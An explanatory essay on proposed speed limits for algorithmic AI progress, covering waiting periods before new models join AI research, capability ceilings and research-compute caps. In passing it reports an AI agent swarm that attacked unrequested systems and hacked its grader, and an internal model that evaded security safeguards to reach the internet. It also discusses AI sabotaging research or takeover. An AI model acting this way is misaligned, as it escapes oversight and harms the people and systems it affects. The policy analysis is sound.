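# Speed Limits on Algorithmic Progress in AI and the Dispute over What Counts as a Slowdown

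## What algorithmic progress is and what limiting its speed would mean

Algorithmic progress in AI is improvement in methods, training recipes and data that lets developers reach the same capability with less computation. Many researchers call it software progress. Since 2025, and far more often since the summer of 2026, researchers, AI company employees and the head of at least one leading AI company have proposed rules to limit its speed. They worry that AI systems now do much of the research behind the next AI systems, and that progress could become too fast for people to check what they are building.

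AI models improve when developers train them with more compute (the arithmetic that chips perform) or find better ways to use the compute they have. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the effect of compute with two OpenAI language models. GPT-3 was basically a scaled-up GPT-2, yet it could translate, hold a conversation and write working code, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text. As an example of better methods, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI, cites the field's switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the Transformers behind today's language models. Better methods also include careful filtering of training data and the "scaffolding" that lets a model use a web browser or work as an agent.

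Researchers put the two together in a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain from better software

Suppose a company trains its new model with 3 times the compute of the old one, using methods that have become 3 times as efficient. Effective compute has increased by a factor of 9, so the new model should be about as capable as one trained with the old methods and 9 times the old model's compute.

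A rule that holds chips constant still allows algorithmic efficiency to grow. If efficiency rises tenfold in a year, a training run that needed 10²⁶ operations last year needs only 10²⁵ this year, and so falls below a legal threshold set at 10²⁶. Forethought, a research organisation, warned in 2025 that fast software progress would soon make rules based on computing power outdated for the leading developers.

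The formula assumes that a better method is worth the same factor at every scale, which may be false. It also fits poorly with distillation, the training of a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Distillation makes an existing level of capability much cheaper to reach, but as Ho points out, it doesn't let a developer exceed the large model's level. So followers can catch up at a different rate than the frontier (the most capable models of the day) advances, though people often use one number for both rates.

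### How fast algorithms improve

Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about 10 times each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50 times. This is one researcher's view in an informal newsletter, and Ho jokes that it might change from day to day. The growth of compute itself is better established. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020. Multiplying the two gives growth in effective compute of roughly 50 times a year, or 10 to 250 times across Ho's range. The dashboard also has growth rates for chip sales and chip performance per dollar, but not for algorithmic progress.

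Other estimates vary widely. The studies of language model training that Ho reviewed have central estimates between 3 and 20 times a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches the figure in its title by tracking the cheapest model to attain each of several capability levels over time, then averaging the trends with subjective weights. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which covers the cost of running models rather than training them, finds that the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It attributes a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers.

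The figures disagree so much because nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly. It is a ratio between the compute a model used and the compute older methods would have needed for the same result, and usually nobody has done the training run that would measure the second number. Researchers have to infer it from released models, using each model's training compute, capability score and release date. Companies often keep the compute secret, and the best models soon score near the maximum on any given benchmark, so few benchmarks remain useful long enough to show a trend.

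With so few data points, a simple method can go badly wrong. One approach picks a capability level and fits a line through the falling compute of the models that reach it. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. Fitting a line through those two models gives an improvement of 5¹² times a year, or about 244 million, which nobody believes. The alternative is a statistical model relating compute, capability and time, but its results depend heavily on its assumptions. One of Ho's papers assumed that every company has equally good software at any given moment. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as 9 times slower. Ho called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

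Most of these estimates also miss much of post-training, the stage after a model's first long pass over text, in which developers teach it to reason and follow instructions. Post-training has contributed a lot to recent gains, but companies publish little about how much compute it takes. Benchmarks can instead overstate progress, since developers can tune a model to do well on tests without making it equally better at real work. I would not base a legal limit on any single number here, and "several times a year" is about as precise as the evidence supports.

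The word "algorithmic" may be misleading. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At a tenfold gain in efficiency per year, that implies a millionfold gain between the two models, though their designs look fairly similar. Ho thinks better data explains much of this gain, and that a few innovations that help more in larger training runs explain part of the rest. Developers have moved from raw web text to heavily filtered and often machine-written data aimed at the tasks they care about. A rule that covered only new algorithms would therefore miss a large part of what people measure as algorithmic progress.

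### AI systems that do AI research

Until recently, people did nearly all the work behind these gains. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, divides that work between research scientists, who come up with hypotheses and decide which ideas should get compute, and research engineers, who write code, fix bugs and build datasets. AI has taken on more of the engineering than of the science. One workshop participant from a frontier company described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than one person could have built.

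Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. By May 2026 the company's model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. In the second quarter the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this "almost certainly" overstates the productivity gain because it measures lines of code and not their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much as they would have without AI, an estimate Anthropic also thinks is somewhat high.

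People still have an edge in judging what to try next, though the evidence is mixed. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and had its models suggest alternatives. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the suggestion of the strongest model, Mythos Preview, 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

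Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research faster. People use the term for different degrees of this process. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it was "starting to happen" across the industry and that AI had advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer. Full recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs and trains its successor without human help, had not arrived by the end of November, when Amodei said that models could become capable of it in the near future. In a simple forecasting model from METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, AI does over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, according to the economics blog Noahpinion.

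Some people fear that algorithmic progress could feed on itself. Better software would let the same chips run more or smarter AI researchers, which would then improve the software further. The mathematician I. J. Good described the end point in 1964 as an "intelligence explosion", and the term now means a rapid, accelerating rise in capability driven by recursive self-improvement.

Whether AI research done by AI speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Economists measure this with a number, *r*, called the returns to research. Doubling all the research effort spent so far multiplies software efficiency by 2^*r*, so if *r* is 2, software becomes 4 times as efficient. If AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, and research effort therefore grows in step with efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last when *r* is above 1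 and more time when it is below 1. Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1, as Ho notes, so they don't settle which will happen.

This simple model leaves out some obstacles. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and training a new model can take months. Forethought judged in 2025 that more efficient experiments and shorter training runs could plausibly get around both. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page lists a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell on another obstacle, the difficulty of dividing research among millions of virtual workers and combining the results. Anthropic has already met a small version of this problem. Once Claude was writing most of the code, human review of it became the bottleneck.

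Experts at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe were split, and those with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress to very advanced systems or a much earlier plateau. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not resolve the disagreement. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech quoted in Scientific American, dismissed the companies' talk of recursive self-improvement as a "hype train". Ho leans against an explosion but sees about a 15% chance that software will improve 100,000-fold in a single year once AI research is automated.

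### What a rule can bound

A rule meant to slow algorithmic progress can limit how fast capabilities improve, the level they reach, or an input to research, or it can require a minimum time between steps.

The most literal speed limit is a cap on the rate of progress itself. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) proposed "AI development speed limits", under which a company would work out how fast it could safely advance and commit to going no faster. In the note's example, a company's training compute requirements halve every 12 months. If AI makes its software progress 3 times faster, they halve every 4 months, and after a year the company has 8 times the effective compute on the same chips. That is comparable to the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The weakness of such a limit is that someone has to measure the rate, and outside estimates of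 it differ by more than a factor of ten. A company could measure it more accurately from its own training records, but regulators would need access to those records.

A limit on the level, or capability ceiling, forbids models above a certain score, either altogether or for certain uses. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes the option of barring models above a set score from AI research. The score could come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and on which the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. A fixed ceiling eventually stops progress in whatever it covers, while one that rises by, say, 7 points a year limits the rate of progress.

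Rules on inputs avoid the need to score models. The obvious input to limit is research compute, which is the compute a company uses for experiments, data generation, AI research agents and training rather than for serving customers. AI Futures Project suggested requiring companies to devote, for example, 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research whose results they publish, which would leave 5% for making models more capable. Auditors can check shares of compute more easily than capability, but they can't tell from those shares how much progress the remaining 5% will produce.

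Limits on time delay the use of new models in AI research. Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Even if training were instant, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations of models a year, each helping to build the next, and a 90-day wait would allow at most 4. Neither wait limits how much each generation can improve on the last. AI Futures Project floated a much longer delay, under which companies could do AI research only with models that had finished training at least 9 months earlier.

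The phrase "speed limit" has been used in more than one sense. Forethought used it in 2025 for a bound on the rate of progress. So did a commentator quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), who admitted to having no idea how to measure it. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among five principles for legislation, but applies the phrase to time, calling the 14-day wait a "first small step towards a speed limit". Häggström quotes and attacks that passage in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). In the broad sense, which includes both uses, a speed limit is any rule that bounds the rate of capability gain, either directly or through an input such as research compute or time. A pause, by contrast, halts frontier gains altogether for a while. "Pacing",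 the word most supporters have preferred since an open letter by AI company employees in July 2026, means choosing the rate of frontier progress deliberately.

A relative slowdown is progress slower than the default trajectory, which is the path forecasters expect AI to take without a speed limit. This progress may still be faster than today's. An absolute slowdown is progress slower than the rate already observed.

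## The case for short waiting periods set by companies and domestic law

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI want AI to keep improving, but more slowly than it would if companies raced each other. Amodei acknowledged that this is only a relative slowdown in September 2026, writing that under his plan progress "will still seem fast". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, urged "extreme caution" the same month and expected AI companies to slow down voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026).

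The idea of a company limiting its own speed is older. Forethought designed its 2025 speed limits for companies' safety policies, in which companies commit to precautions as their models get more capable. It made an exception for a company facing less cautious competitors. Without one, a careful company that slowed down might lose the lead to a careless one. But the exception weakens the limit, because every company can consider its rivals careless and refuse to slow down. A law that binds all the companies in a country mostly avoids this problem. Amodei is asking for such a law, and Anthropic is taking smaller steps on its own in the meantime.

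### Why Amodei wants more time now

Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals to pause AI made little sense at the time because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that year couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models go wrong in ways that researchers can study. He believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers use it to work on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend).

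Amodei changed his mind because of the faster progress since the summer and the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents also tried to hack the grader scoring their work, and some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. The damage was small. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He offers no calculation for that timeline, but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

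His September plan has three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives embedded evaluators, outside assessors such as METR, the kind of access an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and look at how it trains models as well as at the finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
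2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some agreements of this kind would be legally difficult without government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and has since begun working with evaluators. The later steps depend on the first because outsiders otherwise have little way of knowing whether a company has slowed down.

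The November sequel turns much of this into an outline for US law. Companies would have to assess risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The fourth principle is the speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The fifth, "pacing the frontier", includes blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The government could stop a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from selling it.

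Amodei still rejects a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

### How a waiting period works

AI companies have used AI to improve AI for years, for example to write code that filters training data, and few people object to that. Amodei thinks no company should allow the other extreme, full recursive self-improvement. Most current work falls in between, and a regulator would struggle to sort it task by task. A waiting period avoids that sorting because it depends on the model's age.

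Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, in the wording Häggström quotes, starts when the company finishes training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". Human researchers and older models can keep improving future models during that time. The wording also doesn't stop Anthropic from selling the new model or using it for safety research. The restriction ends after 14 days, regardless of what anyone has learned about the model.

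Amodei's proposed law would start with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could increase substantially. It would apply to frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities". The law would have to define that phrase carefully, or a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, none significant on its own. It would also have to specify when training ends, since developers often keep updating a model after its main training run. Anthropic calls its own 14-day waiting period an experiment and may lengthen it, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

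The strictest version is the nine-month minimum age that AI Futures Project suggested for models used in AI research. It covers every model, so nobody has to decide which ones advance the frontier. The delay would also postpone when an AI system becomes able to sabotage research or secretly train its successor to share its goals. The public would probably get each model before the company could use it for research, which would give everyone else some time to react.

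The nine-month rule would be hard to enforce because auditors would have to decide whether what a model was doing counted as AI research. AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies learned to exploit them.

How much these waits matter depends on how long each generation of models takes. Suppose a company has just finished training a model and wants to build six more, one after another, but work on each new model stops completely until the previous model's waiting period ends. The table shows how long all six would take, to the nearest month.

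| Wait after each model | Six models at 6 months each | Six models at 1 month each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 months | 6 months |
| 14 days | 39 months | 9 months |
| 60 days | 48 months | 18 months |
| 90 days | 54 months | 24 months |
| 9 months | 90 months | 60 months |

A 14-day wait lengthens a six-month generation by about 8%, which a company might barely notice, but it lengthens a one-month generation by almost half. A 90-day wait makes a six-month generation take one and a half times as long and a one-month generation four times as long.

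These are upper limits, because in practice researchers would keep working with the newest model the rule allowed. Under the nine-month rule, that model would be one or two generations behind the newest if models came out every six months, and nine generations behind if they came out every month. In the second case, the company would probably stop producing a new generation every month, because it would have lost the help that made this possible. The rule therefore has the most effect when AI is greatly speeding up research. AI Futures Project hopes this will make the rule acceptable to people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be fast, since if they are right, it would do little to slow research.

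In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project used the project's forecasting model to estimate how long waiting periods would delay the arrival of AI that can fully automate AI research and of AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. The model accounts for research that continues during the waits.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
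|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These are the middle values of very wide distributions. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. Even so, the result is well short of the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. An agency could close some of the gap by lengthening the wait, but a wait of 60 to 90 days would gain only a fraction of that time.

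Anthropic has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wants to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. More than 100 staff are also moving to safety work, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

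Amodei calls a six-week wait "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Both could be right, because Anthropic may lose a good part of its lead over a competitor in six weeks, but its researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait. The training run they start in January will therefore be better than the one they would have started in November.

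Some people doubt that the delay is real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle if Anthropic faked a delay it had announced so publicly. Embedded evaluators should be able to settle such questions if they can see the company's training plans and may publish what they find.

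### Altman's rising ceiling

A few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, instead proposed limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Under their proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the ceiling would rise over time. Altman said this could happen as confidence in safety measures increases and human abilities grow, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough.

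OpenAI suggests measuring progress with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports. In its standard form the score is

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability the model gave to each word that came next)

A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely words. Models predict pieces of words, but the idea is the same. Lower perplexity is better, so a ceiling on intelligence would be set as a minimum perplexity.

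The score measures how well a model predicts a body of text and doesn't compare the model with a person, so somebody would still have to decide which perplexity counts as too far beyond people. Altman and Brockman say that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This seems a more useful test than the score, because a model that people can't monitor is dangerous whatever its perplexity.

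If safety research stalls, a 60-day waiting period still ends on day 60 unless an agency extends it, while a ceiling stays in place until developers can show that the safeguards work. But a ceiling doesn't slow a company that is still below it, so the company could race to the limit and be surprised by what it builds on the way.

As Constantin points out, though, OpenAI hasn't yet said where the first ceiling should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. In a commentary on the essay, *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), the education writer Stephen Downes says the proposal amounts to having no limits at all. That may prove too harsh if companies agree on a number, but for now nobody can say which model the ceiling would forbid.

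Before Altman and Brockman suggested limiting how intelligent AI may become, several speakers raised the idea in October at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, according to *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026). Newton warned that a cap would require enforcement powers that don't exist yet. He argued that no single company or country could impose one, and that the US government actively opposed the idea.

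OpenAI has shown that it will pause after something goes wrong. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that in September the company delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI says the delay had "a real competitive cost". It would be harder to pause at a threshold agreed in advance, with no incident to justify it and competitors close behind.

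### Objections from people who want more

Lifland thinks waiting periods are promising and wants longer ones. He also supports compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. He disagrees more with Amodei about whether domestic measures are enough. Amodei writes that the right choices can make AI's risks "very small", and says little about international coordination in the second essay. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the US lead over China allows, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate that agreement. If China refused, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China.

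Amodei has a partial answer, since global coordination was the third step of his September plan. AI Futures Project sees domestic limits as a reasonable place to start, partly because slower American companies would leave Chinese ones less to copy or steal. Amodei and Lifland disagree most about how hard alignment is. If an extra year or two is enough to solve it, national rules might provide enough time. Lifland doubts that anyone is that close to knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI. Neither can cite a demonstration, because nobody has yet aligned such a system.

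They also disagree about Amodei's fifth principle, under which the government blocks models whose safety hasn't kept up. Lifland prefers to cap the compute that companies spend on AI research. In the summer, AI Futures Project had said that limiting risk itself would be ideal if governments could do it well. In its example, outside assessors estimate a 75% chance that AI permanently takes over if development goes at full speed, and about 40% with the limit in place. Spread over three companies, this came to a risk of roughly 1% per company per month. The project acknowledged this was "enormously high" by the standards of aviation, where US regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

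A number like 1% a month is only as reliable as the assessors who produce it, and companies would press them to find less risk. Lifland thinks disputes over blocked models are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is still so poor. He would still give the government the power to block models, because he trusts the companies' judgement even less. A waiting period is cruder, but an auditor can check a date much more easily than a probability.

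Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, objects to Anthropic's 14-day wait in particular. If six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond human control, six such waits would postpone this by 84 days, and Häggström thinks it may well take fewer than six generations. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After reading the new essay, he changed the 50 to 85. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, whatever its competitors do.

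LessWrong commenter RogerDearnaley makes the case for Anthropic in the discussion of StanislavKrym's post. If things have about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60% when someone else does, then stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. The figures are invented for illustration, and the argument depends on Anthropic being much safer than its competitors, which outsiders can't easily check. It also explains why Anthropic wouldn't stop altogether better than why it chose 14 days instead of 60. A longer wait would shrink Anthropic's lead, but the company hasn't shown that it would shrink enough for a less careful competitor to take over.

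Amodei gives another reason for acting alone, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Embedded evaluators fit this pattern. Newton notes that after Anthropic adopted them, OpenAI said it would follow. By the same reasoning, the precedent set by a 14-day wait could matter more than the delay itself.

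Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that this is a real effect but thinks Anthropic's "top" is still "woefully inadequate". Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which pushes others to do the same. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field, and that a company can pull others upward without being in the lead, though less strongly. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to run both races at once. He complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that careful engineering and moderate caution will be enough. But he strongly supports two other parts of the outline, which would let states pass stricter laws than the federal one and keep companies liable for harm they caused through carelessness, even if they complied with the federal law.

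Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, has a more basic objection. He thinks companies with a commercial interest in AI shouldn't set its pace. Anthropic's commercial interest is large. The company raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei's second essay, in what Ortutay describes as the largest initial public offering on record. Anthropic adopted a waiting period of 14 days, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90, and Reuters saw the gap as a sign of investor pressure.

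Amodei's proposed legislation would partly answer Karpf's objection, because a public agency could lengthen the wait and the government could block a model even if the company protested. Until Congress passes such a law, Anthropic sets its own waiting period and judges which of its models advance the frontier.

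## The case for rationing the compute used in AI research

During a waiting period, researchers can run as many experiments as their company's chips allow, provided they use older models. Some people who want slower progress would limit research compute instead. A company could still buy as much compute as it liked, but it could use only part of it for research. The rest would go to customers or safety work.

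Two detailed designs for rationing research compute appeared in the summer of 2026. In June, Felipe Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposed a yearly cap on each company's research compute, with a tax on use below the cap. Calero isn't sure that anyone should slow AI down, and wrote the design for governments that might one day decide to. In August, the AI Futures Project proposed reserving minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, and its members have since revised the idea.

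### Why research compute

AI companies use most of their research compute for experiments, data generation and other trial work, rather than for training finished models. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The figures for two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. A legal limit on the size of single training runs would not restrict the trial work. Calero thinks most algorithmic progress comes from this work, and calls a limit on all research compute "the closest to a speed brake one can achieve".

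Taxing AI use or banning new data centres seems blunter than rationing research compute. A flat tax on AI use would fall on every customer, even though Calero thinks catastrophic misuse and loss of control come mostly from more capable models, and much less from wider use of existing ones. A ban on new data centres would hit customers as hard as researchers, and would also hold back specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

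When a company cuts its research compute, it can use the freed chips to serve customers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, based its own definition of pacing on this idea in August. Under that definition, companies would move compute and staff out of the riskiest automated research and into new products, or into work that makes further automation safer. IFP would ask for this only if companies crossed thresholds that the government had set in advance. It notes that AI might still improve much faster than it does today, so this would be a relative slowdown.

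Some methods would keep improving even if research compute were rationed. FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of a Transformer, came from outside the big AI companies, and companies also learn from each other's published research. The size of the slowdown depends on how strongly the rest of algorithmic progress relies on compute, which nobody knows exactly.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety

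The AI Futures Project spent less than a week on its August proposal and calls it tentative. The proposal would start with the simplest rule, under which companies may use their compute only to serve outside customers and must leave the rest idle. Nobody could train a frontier model, so this amounts to a pause. Companies might prepare by generating training data in advance, and engineers could still find cheaper ways to run existing models. The rule would also leave no compute for safety research, and the group sees it as a stopgap until the government can enforce something better.

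The next step would be to reserve at least 70% of compute for outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The customers' share would keep revenue coming in.

Auditors with the access of a privileged employee would check the share of compute used to serve customers. They would have to look at what the customers were doing, because a company could pay a friendly firm to generate training data with the company's model and send it back, which would count on paper as serving a customer. To prevent this, companies would agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. The AI Futures Project thinks protecting and interviewing whistleblowers might be enough to catch cheating if the penalties were harsh enough, though it would still prefer auditors.

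The safety share is harder to police. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and a regulator knows far less about it than the company does. The group therefore proposes making companies publish the research they do with this share. A company would have little reason to use it to look for a better training method, because it would pay for all the compute and its competitors would get the method for free. Auditors would only have to check that the company published the work. However, any capability advance the research did produce would reach every competitor at once.

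Publishing everything could also make the research worse. Companies would keep their best code and newest methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, and researchers might then learn little about frontier models from the results. The AI Futures Project would let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and ask auditors for permission to withhold more. It would start the safety share at about 5%, so that companies would do little harm if they spent it all on capability, and raise it towards 25% once the rules seemed to work.

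In November, two members of the group published a revised version, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), with a different approach to safety research. The proposal would cap capability research, for example at 15% of compute, and would count any work that improves capability toward the cap, even if it also improves safety. Each company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it and with what code and data. It would publish the totals for capability research and everything else, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every rule short of switching off the chips needs such reports. Even a company under a waiting period could cheat by using its newest model on unmonitored chips.

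On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that basic reporting wouldn't withstand the pressure to cheat that a real slowdown would put on companies. They estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of total compute, a company that appears to be at a 15% cap might be using 21%. Under the August shares, which leave only 5% for capability research, the same error could mean actual use of 11%.

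Sorting the work also involves judgement. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, concluded that no workable definition could pick out exactly the work that ends up improving capabilities. They would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI, and they don't worry about activities that use little compute. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, which would leave nothing to dispute, but companies couldn't then use their remaining compute for safety research or to give the public access to their models. If auditors found the full definition too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping its exemptions for narrow safety work and product development.

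The AI Futures Project modelled the effect of its August shares by assuming that the published safety research would help capability as much as another 5% of compute, in effect giving companies 10% for capability research. For the November version, Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. That is more than twice the delays Lifland estimated for a 60 to 90-day waiting period, though the milestones differ somewhat. Larsen and Dean think even a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up a more durable system.

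A cap could also work alongside a limit on the age of models, and Lifland would adopt both, politics aside. The forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates caps as about as good as age limits or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, while an age limit such as the nine-month rule has more of its effect later.

### When to start

The AI Futures Project is confident that strict limits make sense from roughly the Automated Coder milestone, when a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than its AI. In August, its members' median forecasts for reaching it ranged from 2027 to 2030. Some members thought starting strict limits immediately was clearly good, while others thought it was neutral or only slightly good.

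Starting early lengthens the period before the milestone more than the period after it. If the later period is the dangerous one, starting early is a poor use of a limited lead over other countries. But a government that plans to wait may change its mind, or people may still be arguing about whether AI has reached the milestone when it reaches a more dangerous one. All the members agreed on trying milder limits right away, including a safety share of 5 to 20%. By November, Lifland was writing that companies should begin pacing as soon as possible.

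A capability score would be easier to observe than the Automated Coder milestone, which depends on what companies would rather give up. In the LessWrong post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) asks companies to promise a quarter of their compute to safety once models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The strongest public model in late October, GPT-6 Astra, scored 169. At the recent rate of about 14 points a year, the top score would reach 205 in roughly two and a half years. That threshold is very late, since the AI Futures Project's forecasting model puts AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything at about 210. ptd admits this but thinks companies might agree to the threshold.

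### A cap with a tax below it

Calero would cap the total number of operations a company's chips perform for research each year, including those used in failed experiments. Companies would also pay a tax on research compute above a certain amount, at a rate that rises as they approach the cap, so small companies would pay nothing. A separate cap on single training runs would stop a company from using its whole allowance on one model.

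Companies could earn a larger allowance with an approved safety case, a structured argument that they can manage faster progress safely. Safety research would then bring a company more compute as well as public approval. But the scheme would depend on the judgment of the people who approve the safety cases, and companies would have a great deal to gain from convincing them.

Whether a cap or a tax works better depends on how harm grows with the speed of research. If going slightly too fast could cause a disaster, a cap is better because it keeps companies below the dangerous speed. If each increase in speed does only a little more damage, a tax can discourage faster research without forbidding it. Calero aims the cap at loss of control and catastrophic misuse, and the tax at social disruption that people need time to adapt to.

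A government also has to guess different things. When it sets a cap, it knows how much research compute companies may use but not how much the limit will cost them. When it sets a tax, it knows the extra cost of each unit but has to guess how many units companies will still buy. As AI makes research more valuable, they will buy more. In a very simple model, in which each extra unit is worth less the more a company already uses,

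units bought = value of research ÷ (1 + tax rate)

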